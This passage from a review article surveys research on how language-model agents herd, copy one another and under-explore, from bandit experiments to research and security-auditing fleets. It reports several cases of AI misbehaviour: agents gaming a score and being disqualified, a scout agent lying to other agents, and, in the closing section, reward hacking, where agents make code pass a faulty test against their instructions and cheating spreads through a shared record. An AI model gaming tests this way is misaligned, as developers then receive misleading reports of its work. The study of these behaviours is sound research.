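The song experiment and the opinion experiments gave opposite results on whether more capable models herd more. In the song experiment, Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores on an index of general capability diverged less from their independent choices. The correlation between capability and herding was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. In the opinion experiments, De Marzo and colleagues found in both of their papers that more capable models tended to follow the majority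 more closely. In the later paper, larger models had a stronger majority force than smaller ones in all three model families compared, though the difference was large in only one.

One possible explanation is that the agents choosing songs had lyrics to judge, and a more capable model may judge them better and so rely less on the counts. In the opinion experiments, the agents had almost no information except the list of other agents' opinions, and a more capable model may follow that list more consistently. The reasoning settings also differed. De Marzo and colleagues (2026) turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, while Hashemi and colleagues let the reasoning models reason.

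Nobody has tested this explanation by varying capability, reasoning and the available evidence separately. Reasoning models also had higher capability scores on average, so the song experiment can't show how much reasoning and capability each matter. Even the models that herded least didn't reliably correct false starts.

### Predicting a cascade from one agent

In the opinion experiments, every agent saw the whole group, but agents on a network have different numbers of contacts. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied how a political post spreads among 1,000 agents. They use "information cascade" to mean only that sharing spreads from agent to agent.

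Each agent saw the post and how many of its contacts had shared it, and then decided whether to share it too. If it declined, it decided again whenever more of its contacts had shared. Baumann and Starnini first measured a single agent's response, asking it 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of contacts who had shared. If *f*(*m*, *k*) is the chance that an agent shares when *m* of its *k* contacts have done so, the chance that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have is

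$$F(m,k)=1-\prod_{m'=1}^{m}\big(1-f(m',k)\big)$$

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of sharing after one contact has shared, 20% after two and 30% after three. It declines all three times with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, so about half of such agents will have shared after the third contact does.

From these measurements, Baumann and Starnini predicted how far a post would spread and how many initial sharers it needed to reach most of the network. The predictions closely matched full simulations with 1,000 agents.

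Predictions failed when they used only the fraction of an agent's contacts who had shared a post and ignored how many contacts the agent had. An agent that saw two of its ten contacts share a post almost never shared it. If 20 of its 100 contacts had shared, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Averaging over agents with different numbers of contacts usually made posts seem to spread more easily than they did.

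For a post supporting gun ownership, the averaged response instead underestimated the spread on a network where agents had two contacts on average. An agent with three contacts shared this post 82% of the time after one of them had, compared with at most 23% for the other three posts. When fewer than 2% of agents shared the gun post at the start, it eventually reached 73% of the network. The averaged response replaced the 82% rate with 45% and failed to predict this cascade.

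The full method succeeded partly because of how the experiment was designed. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the measurements covered everything that could affect their choices. All of them ran on one small model, Mistral 7B, with instructions to maximize engagement. Agents doing real work see far more, and a developer would have to include whatever else they respond to in the measurements. But the study shows that testing an agent without neighbours, or with an unrealistic number of them, can mislead developers about how a group will behave.

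### Facts that only one agent has

Agents that can talk to one another could avoid many of these problems by sharing their reasons as well as their choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of whether they do. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also had facts that the others didn't, and together these were enough to show that the other option was better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

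The agents discussed the decision and then voted. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85% of 400 trials, while groups on the other models tested did so in only 17% to 36%. Four agents voting by coin toss would do so 31% of the time, since a tie isn't a majority. More capable models did better, but even the Mythos 5 groups did much worse than a single agent with all the facts, which chose correctly nearly every time. The models could therefore understand the evidence once they had it.

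Anthropic compares this to human groups, where people tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Those with other information may never mention it, or may stop pressing it once the rest seem to agree. The test didn't include human groups working on the same decisions, so it can't show whether agents are worse at this than people.

In Anthropic's test, as in an information cascade, the group already had the evidence it needed and didn't have to explore further. But the agents could say anything to one another, whereas people in a cascade see only each other's choices. The facts the agents failed to share or act on were also decisive, unlike the weak private signals in a cascade. The agents therefore needed to make better use of open communication, which a group in a cascade doesn't have.

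Making agents more willing to believe one another also makes them easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of whom sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), cited by Hashemi and colleagues, found a similar trade-off in 23 models. Measures that made models better at resisting wrong answers from their peers generally also made them less willing to accept right ones. Reasoning helped models do both on questions they could work out for themselves, but the trade-off remained on two harder sets of questions.

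## Do language-model agents explore less when they can see one another?

To find out whether copying costs agents any reward, researchers can give them the same bandit problem alone and in groups.

### How one model explores

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model to choose 100 times between two planets, X and Y, to look for gold. When both planets held gold on 25% of visits, the models nearly always went to X first and soon settled on one planet. With the models' randomness turned down, 80% or more of the visits went to one planet in at least 90% of runs. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets about 3% of the time. People in an earlier experiment divided their choices about evenly.

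Settling on one planet did no harm there, because the two were equally good. In a second version, X held gold on 75% of visits and Y on 25%. With low or moderate randomness, the models found gold about 73 or 74 times in 100, close to the 75 expected from always choosing X. But they nearly always tried X first, so the test doesn't show how well they would have recovered from starting on Y. Turning up the randomness didn't produce useful exploration. At the highest setting, Gemini left a planet after a third of its successes and half of its failures, and found gold only 50 times in 100, the same as expected from choosing at random.

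These models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason first. *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* found that models behave more like people when they can think before choosing. In a simple bandit task, models that could think first did about as much directed exploration (choosing an option because they knew little about it) as people. When rewards changed over time, they were worse at directed exploration than people, although their regret was sometimes similar.

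Newer models can at least tell which option has the best average so far. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, showed models a list of results from five arms and asked for the arm with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, but GPT-5-mini was always right. Models were also good at suggesting a few promising candidates from a very large set, such as a catalogue of films. Deciding when to try an option that looks worse remains difficult. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that even an option's name can sway that decision.

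*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a bandit problem in which the arms were other agents. An agent passed 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%. Before each choice, the agent saw both peers' records and a reminder that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored. The UCB1 algorithm usually sent most questions to the better peer while still testing the other. GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, tended to settle on one peer within a few rounds, often the worse one.

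An agent that sent every question to the worse peer would get only five fewer right on average than one that always used the better peer, and 50 questions are too few to tell such similar peers apart reliably. Committing so early was a mistake whichever peer the agent chose. The same habit lost more right answers when the peers differed more. Qwen often stayed with a peer that was right 10% of the time when the other was right 50%. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models, but much less than UCB1.

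Part of Qwen's problem was arithmetic. In a follow-up with two peers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%, Qwen was mostly using the worse peer by the last ten rounds in half of all runs. Picking a peer at random at the start and never switching would have done no worse. Qwen ended up mostly using the worse peer in only 23% of runs when the instructions included the UCB formula, and in none when a calculator worked out the scores and Qwen only had to act on them.

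### Why several short searches can beat a long one

If a model commits too early, giving it more time may not help much. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, tested this with three search problems that contained traps, which are mediocre solutions that are easy to find. In one problem, the model explored a tree of hidden rewards. Some branches started with high rewards but hardly improved, while others started low and ended high. With 48 queries, GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) reached 63% of the maximum reward on average. A few lines of code that mixed exploration with exploitation reached 96%.

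The researchers then split the 48 queries among four separate runs of 12, which couldn't see one another, and kept the best result. GPT-5's score rose to 94%. Splitting helps a searcher that gets stuck, because each new run is another chance to start somewhere better. It can't help a searcher that already uses its queries as well as possible, since a single run could have made the same 48 queries.

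If *q*(*x*) is the chance that one run succeeds with a budget of *x*, then *p* separate runs with equal shares of that budget do better when

$$1-\left(1-q(x/p)\right)^p>q(x)$$

Suppose a full-length run succeeds 20% of the time, and a run a quarter as long succeeds 10% of the time. At least one of four short runs will then succeed about 34% of the time. Short runs have less of an advantage when a long run usually succeeds. On another of the three problems, where GPT-5 had already scored 78%, four separate runs scored 76%.

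Isolation can therefore help language models even when it would not help an ideal searcher, so a fair test of a connected group must compare it with the same number of isolated agents, not with one agent working alone.

### Ten agents and 25 arms

Jha and colleagues ran this comparison with groups of ten agents, all on the same model, which chose among 25 arms for 100 rounds. They drew each arm's average payoff at random from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which gives most arms a low payoff and a few a much higher one. The highest of 25 such draws is about 3.8 on average.

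In the social groups, an agent could look at one peer's latest arm and payoff before choosing its own arm. It learned nothing else about its peers, whereas Anthropic's research agents had a shared forum. Each agent tried to maximize only its own reward. It could write up to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text) per round, including all its reasoning about peers and arms. Unused tokens expired, and an agent that ran out before choosing an arm earned nothing. The solo groups played the same game but could not look at peers.

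To check that peers' results were useful, the researchers also ran the game without language models. Solo agents used UCB to choose an arm, and social agents also used it beforehand to decide whose result to look at, if anyone's. The social agents each earned about 25.7 more over the 100 rounds, or 0.26 more per round. A solo agent needs 25 rounds just to try every arm once, and the social agents gained mainly by finding good arms sooner.

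The three language models, all fairly small ones, showed no such clear benefit. Agents that think about their peers may write more, so Jha and colleagues also compared the groups at matched cost:

$$\Delta J(C)=J_{\text{social}}(C)-J_{\text{solo}}(C)$$

Here *J*(*C*) is the average reward per agent in a round, measured once the whole group has used *C* tokens. A positive difference means that agents who could see one another were earning more for the same total number of tokens.

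| Model | Change in total reward | Difference per round at matched cost | Change in reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | +0.14 | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | +0.37 | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −1.24 | −52% |

With only eight sets of arms per model, none of the matched-cost differences is statistically significant after correction for three comparisons. For Qwen and Ministral, the results are too noisy to rule out a benefit as large as the one UCB got. The clearest result is that GPT-OSS earned about half as much reward per token when its agents could see one another.

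### How good copies can narrow a search

When a GPT-OSS agent pulled a copied arm and had also found at least one arm itself, the copied arm had a higher average payoff than the agent's own best discovery 93.2% of the time. Copying bad arms therefore doesn't explain the agents' poor results. But the social groups quickly came to use far fewer different arms than the solo groups.

A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose ten agents each try one of the 25 arms at random, and one try reveals what an arm pays. Together they will try about eight different arms, with a two-in-three chance of missing the best one. If everyone then copies the best arm found, every agent that switches is better off. But if they all stay there, nobody will try the other 17 arms. With payoffs like those in the experiment, the best of eight arms pays about 2.7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the best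 of 25.

If each agent had tried three different arms before copying, the chance of missing the best one would have been only 28%. Jha and colleagues identify this as a conflict the anthropologist Alan Rogers described in 1988, in which copying benefits the individual, but if everyone copies, nobody finds a better option.

The 93.2% figure is also less impressive than it sounds. An agent that starts copying early has tried few arms itself, so the best arm it has found is easy to beat. Measuring how close the copied arms came to the best of all 25 would be a better test of the group's success.

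The fall in variety doesn't prove that the agents were free-riding, because greedy learners would also try fewer arms if they saw a good one sooner.

Trying fewer arms doesn't always reduce rewards. In another version of the game, agents started with no arms and had to give up a round's payoff to discover a new one or look at a peer's. All three models discovered fewer arms when they could see one another, but GPT-OSS agents earned about 0.82 more per round than they did alone, although the standard error was 0.47, so this could be chance. The gain nearly disappeared when payoffs changed every 25 rounds and became a tiny loss when they changed every ten. This fits the theory that a lack of variety hurts a group more when the best option changes.

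### Making agents search for themselves

Jha and colleagues next tried to fix problems in the social groups. Some agents ran out of tokens before choosing an arm. Qwen agents chose one in 98% of rounds when alone, but in only 81% when they could see peers. Reserving half of each agent's tokens for the choice raised the social groups' rate by almost 20 percentage points.

To widen the search, the researchers randomly selected 15% of all agent-rounds. In those rounds, the agent couldn't look at a peer and had to choose an arm it had neither tried nor seen anyone else use, if any were left. This made the average agent search independently about 15 times. As a result, GPT-OSS's social agents used a wider variety of arms, equivalent to about 1.3 more.

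The researchers made the same changes to the solo groups, so that any remaining difference would be due to seeing peers. Both changes fixed the problem they targeted, but neither made social groups reliably better than solo ones. With half the tokens reserved, Qwen and Ministral did slightly better in social groups than in solo ones, while GPT-OSS still did worse.

Ministral's results with forced search help to explain why. Its solo agents gained about 1.03 per round and its social agents only 0.33. The solo agents gained so much that they must have been exploring too little even without peers to copy. The social agents also more often failed to choose an arm than before. Their completion rate fell by 12 percentage points, compared with less than four for the solo agents, which probably reduced their gain.

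An agent that has found a good arm still has to recognize and use it. Jha and colleagues conclude that the models were poor at weighing their own findings against what they had seen others do, a problem that neither extra tokens nor forced exploration would fix.

A separate experiment supports the idea that choosing was the weak point. Agents scheduled 16 jobs with different deadlines and profits, using one of eight written procedures. When a simple algorithm chose the procedure and the language model only carried it out, results improved in five of the six combinations of model and group type. This also saved tokens, so better choices may not explain all of the improvement. Most of the large advantage that social groups first showed over solo agents disappeared once every agent could get all eight procedures. Until then, solo agents had no way to get the better ones.

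### Skill files and family trees

The bandit agents could copy a discovery but couldn't improve it. In the second half of the study, agents revised skill files, so one agent's improvement could become the starting point for another's. They worked on IFBench, which tests whether an answer meets several conditions that a program can check.

Groups of five agents started from the same file and worked for 49 rounds. In each round, an agent could revise a file, retest one, change nothing or, in the social groups, copy a peer's latest file. Every agent practised on the same 100 examples, and the researchers measured accuracy on 200 others. They used two models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash, with six groups of each kind.

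At equal cost, social groups scored 0.14 percentage points higher than solo groups for GPT-OSS and 0.98 points higher for GLM. Neither difference is statistically significant. GLM's social groups improved sooner, but the solo groups had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS's social groups used about a third fewer tokens while learning. Part of this saving came from the experiment's rules, which required an agent to test a new revision on all 100 examples but let it copy a file together with its score.

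To see where the final files came from, Jha and colleagues grouped them into lineages. A lineage contains every file that descends from the same first revision of the original.

| | GPT-OSS, social | GPT-OSS, solo | GLM, social | GLM, solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineages among the five final files | 1 | 4.83 | 2.33 | 5 |
| Revisions behind each final file | 3.50 | 3.67 | 5.57 | 5.67 |
| Rounds spent copying | 36% | None | 8% | None |

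Solo agents can't copy, so five of them will almost always end with five lineages, but every GPT-OSS social group ended with just one. All five agents had built on the same early discovery and abandoned any others. They had kept improving their files, since each final file had about as many revisions behind it as a solo agent's. In 83% of cases, agents had copied a revised file and then revised it again.

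The social groups relied on one lineage but were about as accurate as the solo groups. Relying on one lineage might matter more in a longer run, if that lineage reached its limit and a neglected one could have improved further, but the experiment didn't test this.

### When to look at a peer

GLM's agents did most of their copying early, and its social groups also improved sooner, which suggested that copying early helped. Jha and colleagues tested this by giving each agent four chances to look at a peer. Some agents had all four in the first ten rounds, while others had one in each quarter of the run.

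GLM groups that spread out their observations of one another finished 2.42 percentage points above those that looked early and 3.00 points above solo groups, although the second figure is less certain. GPT-OSS groups showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant. Peers have more to offer after they have had time to work alone. When GLM agents looked early, 21% of the files they copied were still the original that everyone had started with, compared with 4% when they spread their observations out.

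Bernstein, Shore and Lazer found in 2018 that groups of people can also do better when members communicate only from time to time, because members go back to exploring on their own during the breaks.

Choosing the right peer seemed to matter less. Jha and colleagues replaced the models' decisions with two simple rules for choosing between revising a file and copying a particular peer. One rule used upper confidence bounds (UCB) and the other chose at random. Both used over 75% fewer tokens than a standard program that searched alone, and both finished within about one percentage point of its accuracy. The UCB rule showed no clear advantage over random choice, perhaps because good files spread so fast that the peers soon had nearly identical scores.

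### Sixteen agents that start in the same place

The bandit and skill-file experiments varied whether agents could see one another, but not the network that connected them. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) repeated Mason and Watts's experiment on the same eight networks, with 16 agents running GPT-OSS-120B in place of people. Each agent searched a map of 101 by 101 squares for high payoffs over 15 rounds and could see everything its three neighbours had tried.

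The agents copied more than people did. From the second round on, 77% of their choices were within three squares of a neighbour's previous choice, compared with 54% for people. By the last round, agents were on average two or three squares apart, while people were still about ten squares apart.

The agents' main problem, however, was starting in the same place rather than copying. In almost every game, all 16 began at the exact centre of the map, so together they learned no more from the first round than one agent could have learned alone. The researchers then added one sentence to the first round's instructions, asking each agent to choose its starting square at random. This raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of a possible 100, more than three times the largest effect of changing the network. The agents with random starts copied even more than before, at 86%, but by then they had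 found different things to copy.

With random starts, groups also earned more on networks that spread information faster, as Mason and Watts's participants had, but the network made no clear difference when the starts were identical.

Two standard search programs designed for this kind of problem copied about 75% of the time and ended up just as close together, yet they came within a point of the maximum payoff in over 90% of games, compared with 25% to 54% for the default language-model agents. The correlation between how much an individual copied and how much it earned was about 0.9 for the programs, 0.69 for people and only 0.25 for the default agents. The agents may have copied where their neighbours were without giving enough weight to what those neighbours earned. The agent results all come from one model with one set of instructions, and other models may not begin at the centre.

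### When copying helps the group

More copying can also increase exploration, if the agents copy someone who explores. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) gave ten agents a bandit task in which exploration is a public good. In each of 20 rounds, an agent either took a safe reward of 10 or spent 8 to pull an unknown arm. That arm always returned 24, for a profit of 16, and once anyone had tried it, a public message revealed the best reward found so far.

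The researchers added links that let one agent see another's past choices, but not its payoffs. Scores counted later rounds slightly less than earlier ones. The group scored 1,823 on average with no links and 2,031 with all 90 possible links. It would have scored about 2,053 if every agent had chosen the unknown arm from the start, so the links made up most of the difference. Rearranging a fixed number of links changed the score by less than 2%.

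This is the opposite of under-exploration, but the game made it likely. The unknown arm was always the better one, so an agent that copied an explorer could only gain. It was also the only unknown arm, so copying couldn't keep agents from trying others. If the arm had paid 12 instead of 24, leaving a profit of only 4, the same copying could have spread a mistake.

Ilami and Heydari saw this kind of harm in other games. In one, agents could put tokens into a shared pool. Each token returned half a token to the agent that gave it, but five tokens to the group. More links led agents to copy one another's low contributions, and the group's score fell from 9,299 with no links to 5,514 when every agent was linked to every other. More links also hurt in a game where agents did best by avoiding a crowded bar. The arrangement of links also mattered in these games, and two tight clusters joined by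 a bridge did worst. The experiment used only Qwen2.5-7B, and more capable models might respond differently to the same incentives.

### Groups that mix two models

Developers could also try to keep a group exploring by mixing models with different habits. In *Context-Dependent Parameter Modulation and Phase Transition-like Behavior in Social Learning*, Horibe, Abe and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a social bandit task in which the environment changed. GPT-5.2 agents quickly began to explore less and conformed strongly, which led to collective lock-in, while Claude agents kept exploring.

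Mixed groups showed a sharp threshold at two GPT agents for every three Claude agents. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed a great deal with the make-up of the group, while Claude's stayed close to normal at the threshold. Learning models that gave each agent a fixed rule couldn't account for these changes. A developer who tested each language model alone might therefore fail to predict how a mixed group would behave. Such tests did work well for the simple sharing decisions that Baumann and Starnini studied.

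Horibe and colleagues' abstract gives no group sizes or rewards, so it doesn't show how much reward the groups lost by locking in or how gradual the change was on either side of the threshold. In Banihashem and colleagues' theory, a small share of determined explorers can rescue a group, but the theory assumes that the best arm never changes and that the explorers keep exploring whatever the others do. In a changing environment, a few explorers might not find the new best arm quickly enough, or the rest of the group might not follow them to it.

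## What happens in working fleets that share their findings?

When agents do real work, nobody has listed in advance the methods they could try or knows how well the best one would do. Researchers therefore can't calculate, as they can in a bandit experiment, how much a group loses by giving up on an option too soon. They have to rely on the best score the agents reach and some measure of how many different methods they try.

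### Nine research agents

Anthropic's nine research agents, which shared a forum and a code store, worked on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A small, weak language model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn the task from those labels. The weak model stands in for people who may one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored each method by the share of a performance gap it recovered:

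$$\text{PGR}=\frac{A_{\text{trained}}-A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}}-A_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here *A*_weak is the weak model's accuracy, *A*_ceiling is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels, and *A*_trained is the strong model's accuracy with the method being tested. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

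Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days (800 agent-hours in total) for about $18,000. Each agent had started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as examining the strong model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight. A second team of nine agents, which started without these suggestions, soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Anthropic reports that this team still almost tripled the human score, which puts it a little below 0.7.

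To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions) and data filtering. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' current ideas:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{11}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of agents working in family *i*. If all nine agents are in one family, the entropy is zero. It is 1.6 bits if they split evenly among three families and 3.2 bits if each is in a different one. Entropy fell quickly in the team without suggestions, whose agents crowded into a few families, but stayed much higher in the other team.

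The first team's score shows that much better methods were available, so the second team seems to have explored too little, but this doesn't show that copying was the reason. Both teams had the forum, and nine copies of one model with the same instructions may all start with the same idea before reading anything. One hint of this is that when the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, during development, that pool was also heavily skewed towards self-training. The forum may then have made the crowding worse, but we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

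There was also only one team of each kind. The published error bands come from resampling the agents within each team. Agents who read the same forum are not independent, so the bands probably understate the uncertainty. The suggestions may have helped by pointing the agents to good ideas, as well as by keeping them from all trying the same thing.

The scores may also be inflated, because agents could submit as many times as they liked, and some tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught gaming the score. On problems the agents had not worked on, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, they found no significant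 improvement.

### Taking the forum away

Some of the same researchers did remove the forum in a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They ran teams of five agents on Claude Opus 4.8, and each team looked for ways to train a small model out of one bad habit, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes. For that habit, the team with a forum closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, and the team without one closed 17.1%. This is only weak evidence that sharing helped, because each figure comes from a single run and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than these two figures do. The comparison also covers only the teams' scores, not the variety of what they tried.

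The researchers tested different starting points more thoroughly, with seven runs of each kind of team. The task was to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Some teams started with five different proposals from human researchers, some with one proposal that all five agents shared, and some with none. Different proposals widened the search at first, to 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared proposal, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. All three kinds of team ended up near 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3, and their scores were too close to tell apart.

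Different starting points kept one team's ideas varied for days but another's only briefly. This might be because the suggestions in the first study were vague and the proposals in the second were detailed, or because the studies used different models, problems or team sizes.

In the follow-up, how widely a team explored wasn't closely related to how well it scored across ten bad habits. On two of the habits, most of the team switched training methods partway through because the second method worked better, which agents in lock-in could not have done. But the teams may still have missed good methods. In two extra runs, agents could test only ideas that an AI judge rated as surprising, and they matched the ordinary team's score on one habit and beat it on the other. In a separate behavioural test, one of the surprising methods was much safer than the ordinary team's best method, and the other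 was less safe.

Agents can also return to neglected options if something pushes them to. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, which analysed 10,000 experiments in 2026, describes agents that shared a leaderboard and converged on one successful component. The entropy of their choices fell from about 2.8 to 0.8, then rose to 3.8 when "diversity budgets" led them to explore again. They later converged on the same component again, so it may well have been the right choice.

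### Shared results and shared instructions

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to separate the effects of sharing from those of identical instructions. Its agents tried to improve the training of a small language model within strict limits on time and file size. The score is the number of bits the model needs per byte of unseen text, so lower is better, and the agents started from 1.0810. The shared record listed earlier proposals, code changes, scores and failures.

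| Arrangement, 200 trials each | Effective number of ideas | Best score | Trials that set a new best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists with the record | 134.8 | 1.0731 | 16 |
| Ten specialists without it | 121.7 | 1.0774 | 3 |
| Ten agents with identical instructions and the record | 41.1 | 1.0745 | 10 |
| One agent with general instructions | 61.9 | 1.0754 | 14 |

The effective number of ideas is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same entropy. Specialists, each responsible for one part of the training process, had slightly more varied ideas when they could see the record. Ten agents with identical instructions had fewer different ideas than a single agent did. In this case, variety was low among agents with identical instructions, and sharing results did not visibly reduce it.

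The specialists without the record had plenty of varied ideas but got the worst score, because they couldn't learn from one another's failures. They could have learned from the record that the best version so far was already close to the time limit. Instead they kept exceeding it, in 61.5% of their trials, compared with 19% for specialists who could see the record.

Ning and colleagues didn't test ten agents with identical instructions and no record, so their results can't show whether sharing narrows the search of identical agents. They also measured variety by comparing the wording of proposals, and specialists with different jobs will naturally use different words. They ran each arrangement only once.

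Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) also found in *AReaL-RSI* that roles matter. Their agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced faster programs than independent agents in all seven comparisons, by 1.9% to 27.5%. They also beat agents that shared without specialised roles, by 1.3% to 33.9%.

Those ranges imply that sharing without roles was sometimes worse than not sharing at all. In the comparison where roles helped most, programs from agents that only shared took 1/(1 − 0.339), or 1.51, times as long to run as those from agents with roles. Programs from independent agents took at most 1/(1 − 0.275), or 1.38, times as long, so the programs from agents that only shared took at least 9% longer to run than the independent agents' programs. By the same reasoning, sharing without roles was slightly better than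 not sharing in at least one other case.

Agents can also get stuck without any neighbours to copy. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) describes eight separate runs of one model from the same starting point. The runs stalled for long periods at quite different scores, and each mostly stayed within its own group of similar solutions. Because they got stuck on different solutions, a developer could still keep the best result, as JafariRaviz and colleagues did when they split one search into several.

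### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

In August 2026, Anthropic described a larger group of agents that shared findings without obviously narrowing their search. The 45 agents had the same instructions and a common forum, and they looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, independent agents searched assigned sections of the code.

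With Claude Mythos Preview, the sharing group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But the independent agents were confined to the core directories, while the sharing group could search anywhere and made about half its findings outside those directories. In the core directories alone, the sharing group found about five flaws per million tokens, even counting the tokens it spent elsewhere. Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable.

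Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the methods complement each other. Those 12 are a small share of the sharing group's 266 flaws but more than half of the independent agents' 21. The sharing group missed nine flaws that the independent agents found. The independent agents missed 254 that the sharing group found, many of them in places the independent agents weren't looking.

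The rules of the task probably helped to keep the search wide. Each software flaw counts only once, so an agent gains nothing by reporting one that is already on the forum, whereas everyone who copies a good bandit arm gets the reward. From each post, the other agents learn what they no longer need to look for. They may also learn which kinds of search are working, and copying those could still have narrowed the group's search.

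Specialisation worked against that. The agents built their own tools and became specialists in particular types of flaw. An agent with a good tool for one type has a reason to keep using it, even when another agent is doing well with something else. So agents that began with identical instructions came to differ through their own work, whereas Ning and colleagues assigned roles in advance. The group was still finding flaws at a roughly constant rate when the run ended, which could mean that its search had stayed varied or simply that there were many flaws left to find.

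Anthropic didn't measure the variety of the agents' methods, and it didn't test a group of 45 agents that could search anywhere but had no forum. So the experiment shows that a fleet that shares its findings can be productive, but not how much the sharing contributed.

Agents that share a forum don't necessarily use one another's work. In a second Anthropic experiment, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview could have built on each other's code, but they mostly worked separately and avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to files they had written themselves.

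### When sharing multiplies success

A fairer comparison gives sharing and independent agents the same task, model and resources. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, did this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely finishes a game on its own, though newer models finish them easily. Teams of five finished 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best result from five independent agents. Matching the team would have taken 33 independent agents.

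Sharing helps a lot when a task has several hard steps in a row. Suppose a game has three hard levels and each agent has a 20% chance of solving each one. An agent working alone has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of finishing the game, and the chance that at least one of five independent agents finishes is about 4%. If the five share every solution, the team passes a level whenever any member solves it. Its chance of passing each level is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and its chance of finishing the game is about 30%.

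Something like this happened in one of the games. None of 64 agents working alone finished it, but teams of five did so in 65% of their attempts. However, the teams finished only four of the 25 games in any attempt. They also used nearly twice as many tokens as five independent agents, and with a small budget the independent agents did better.

These teams had instructions to protect variety. Each agent had to claim an approach that no teammate had claimed. It could adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and it still had to keep at least one difference of its own. The results are therefore evidence for this way of sharing rather than for forums in general.

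The advantage disappeared on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done by typing commands, where teams of two did no better than two independent agents. Park and colleagues' explanation is that a player can tell when it has passed a level, whereas feedback on these tasks may not show which of two unfinished solutions is better. Agents may then drop good work to follow something worse.

Even on tasks with a clear score, sharing may only delay when a group stops improving. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), teams of four agents that communicated led independent agents by 13% on one programming problem but were slightly behind on another. Every team's progress eventually flattened. In one test, 30 more proposals from each agent improved the result by only 1.4%.

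### How cheating spreads between agents

So far, the agents have mostly copied things that worked. They can also copy a trick that earns a good score without doing the job. The reward the agents see then differs from the one the developer cares about. More exploration wouldn't necessarily help, because the honest alternatives score worse.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty visible test, which a correct program would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test.

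Agents running the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round, with each entry marked accepted or rejected. An automatic check accepted any program that passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

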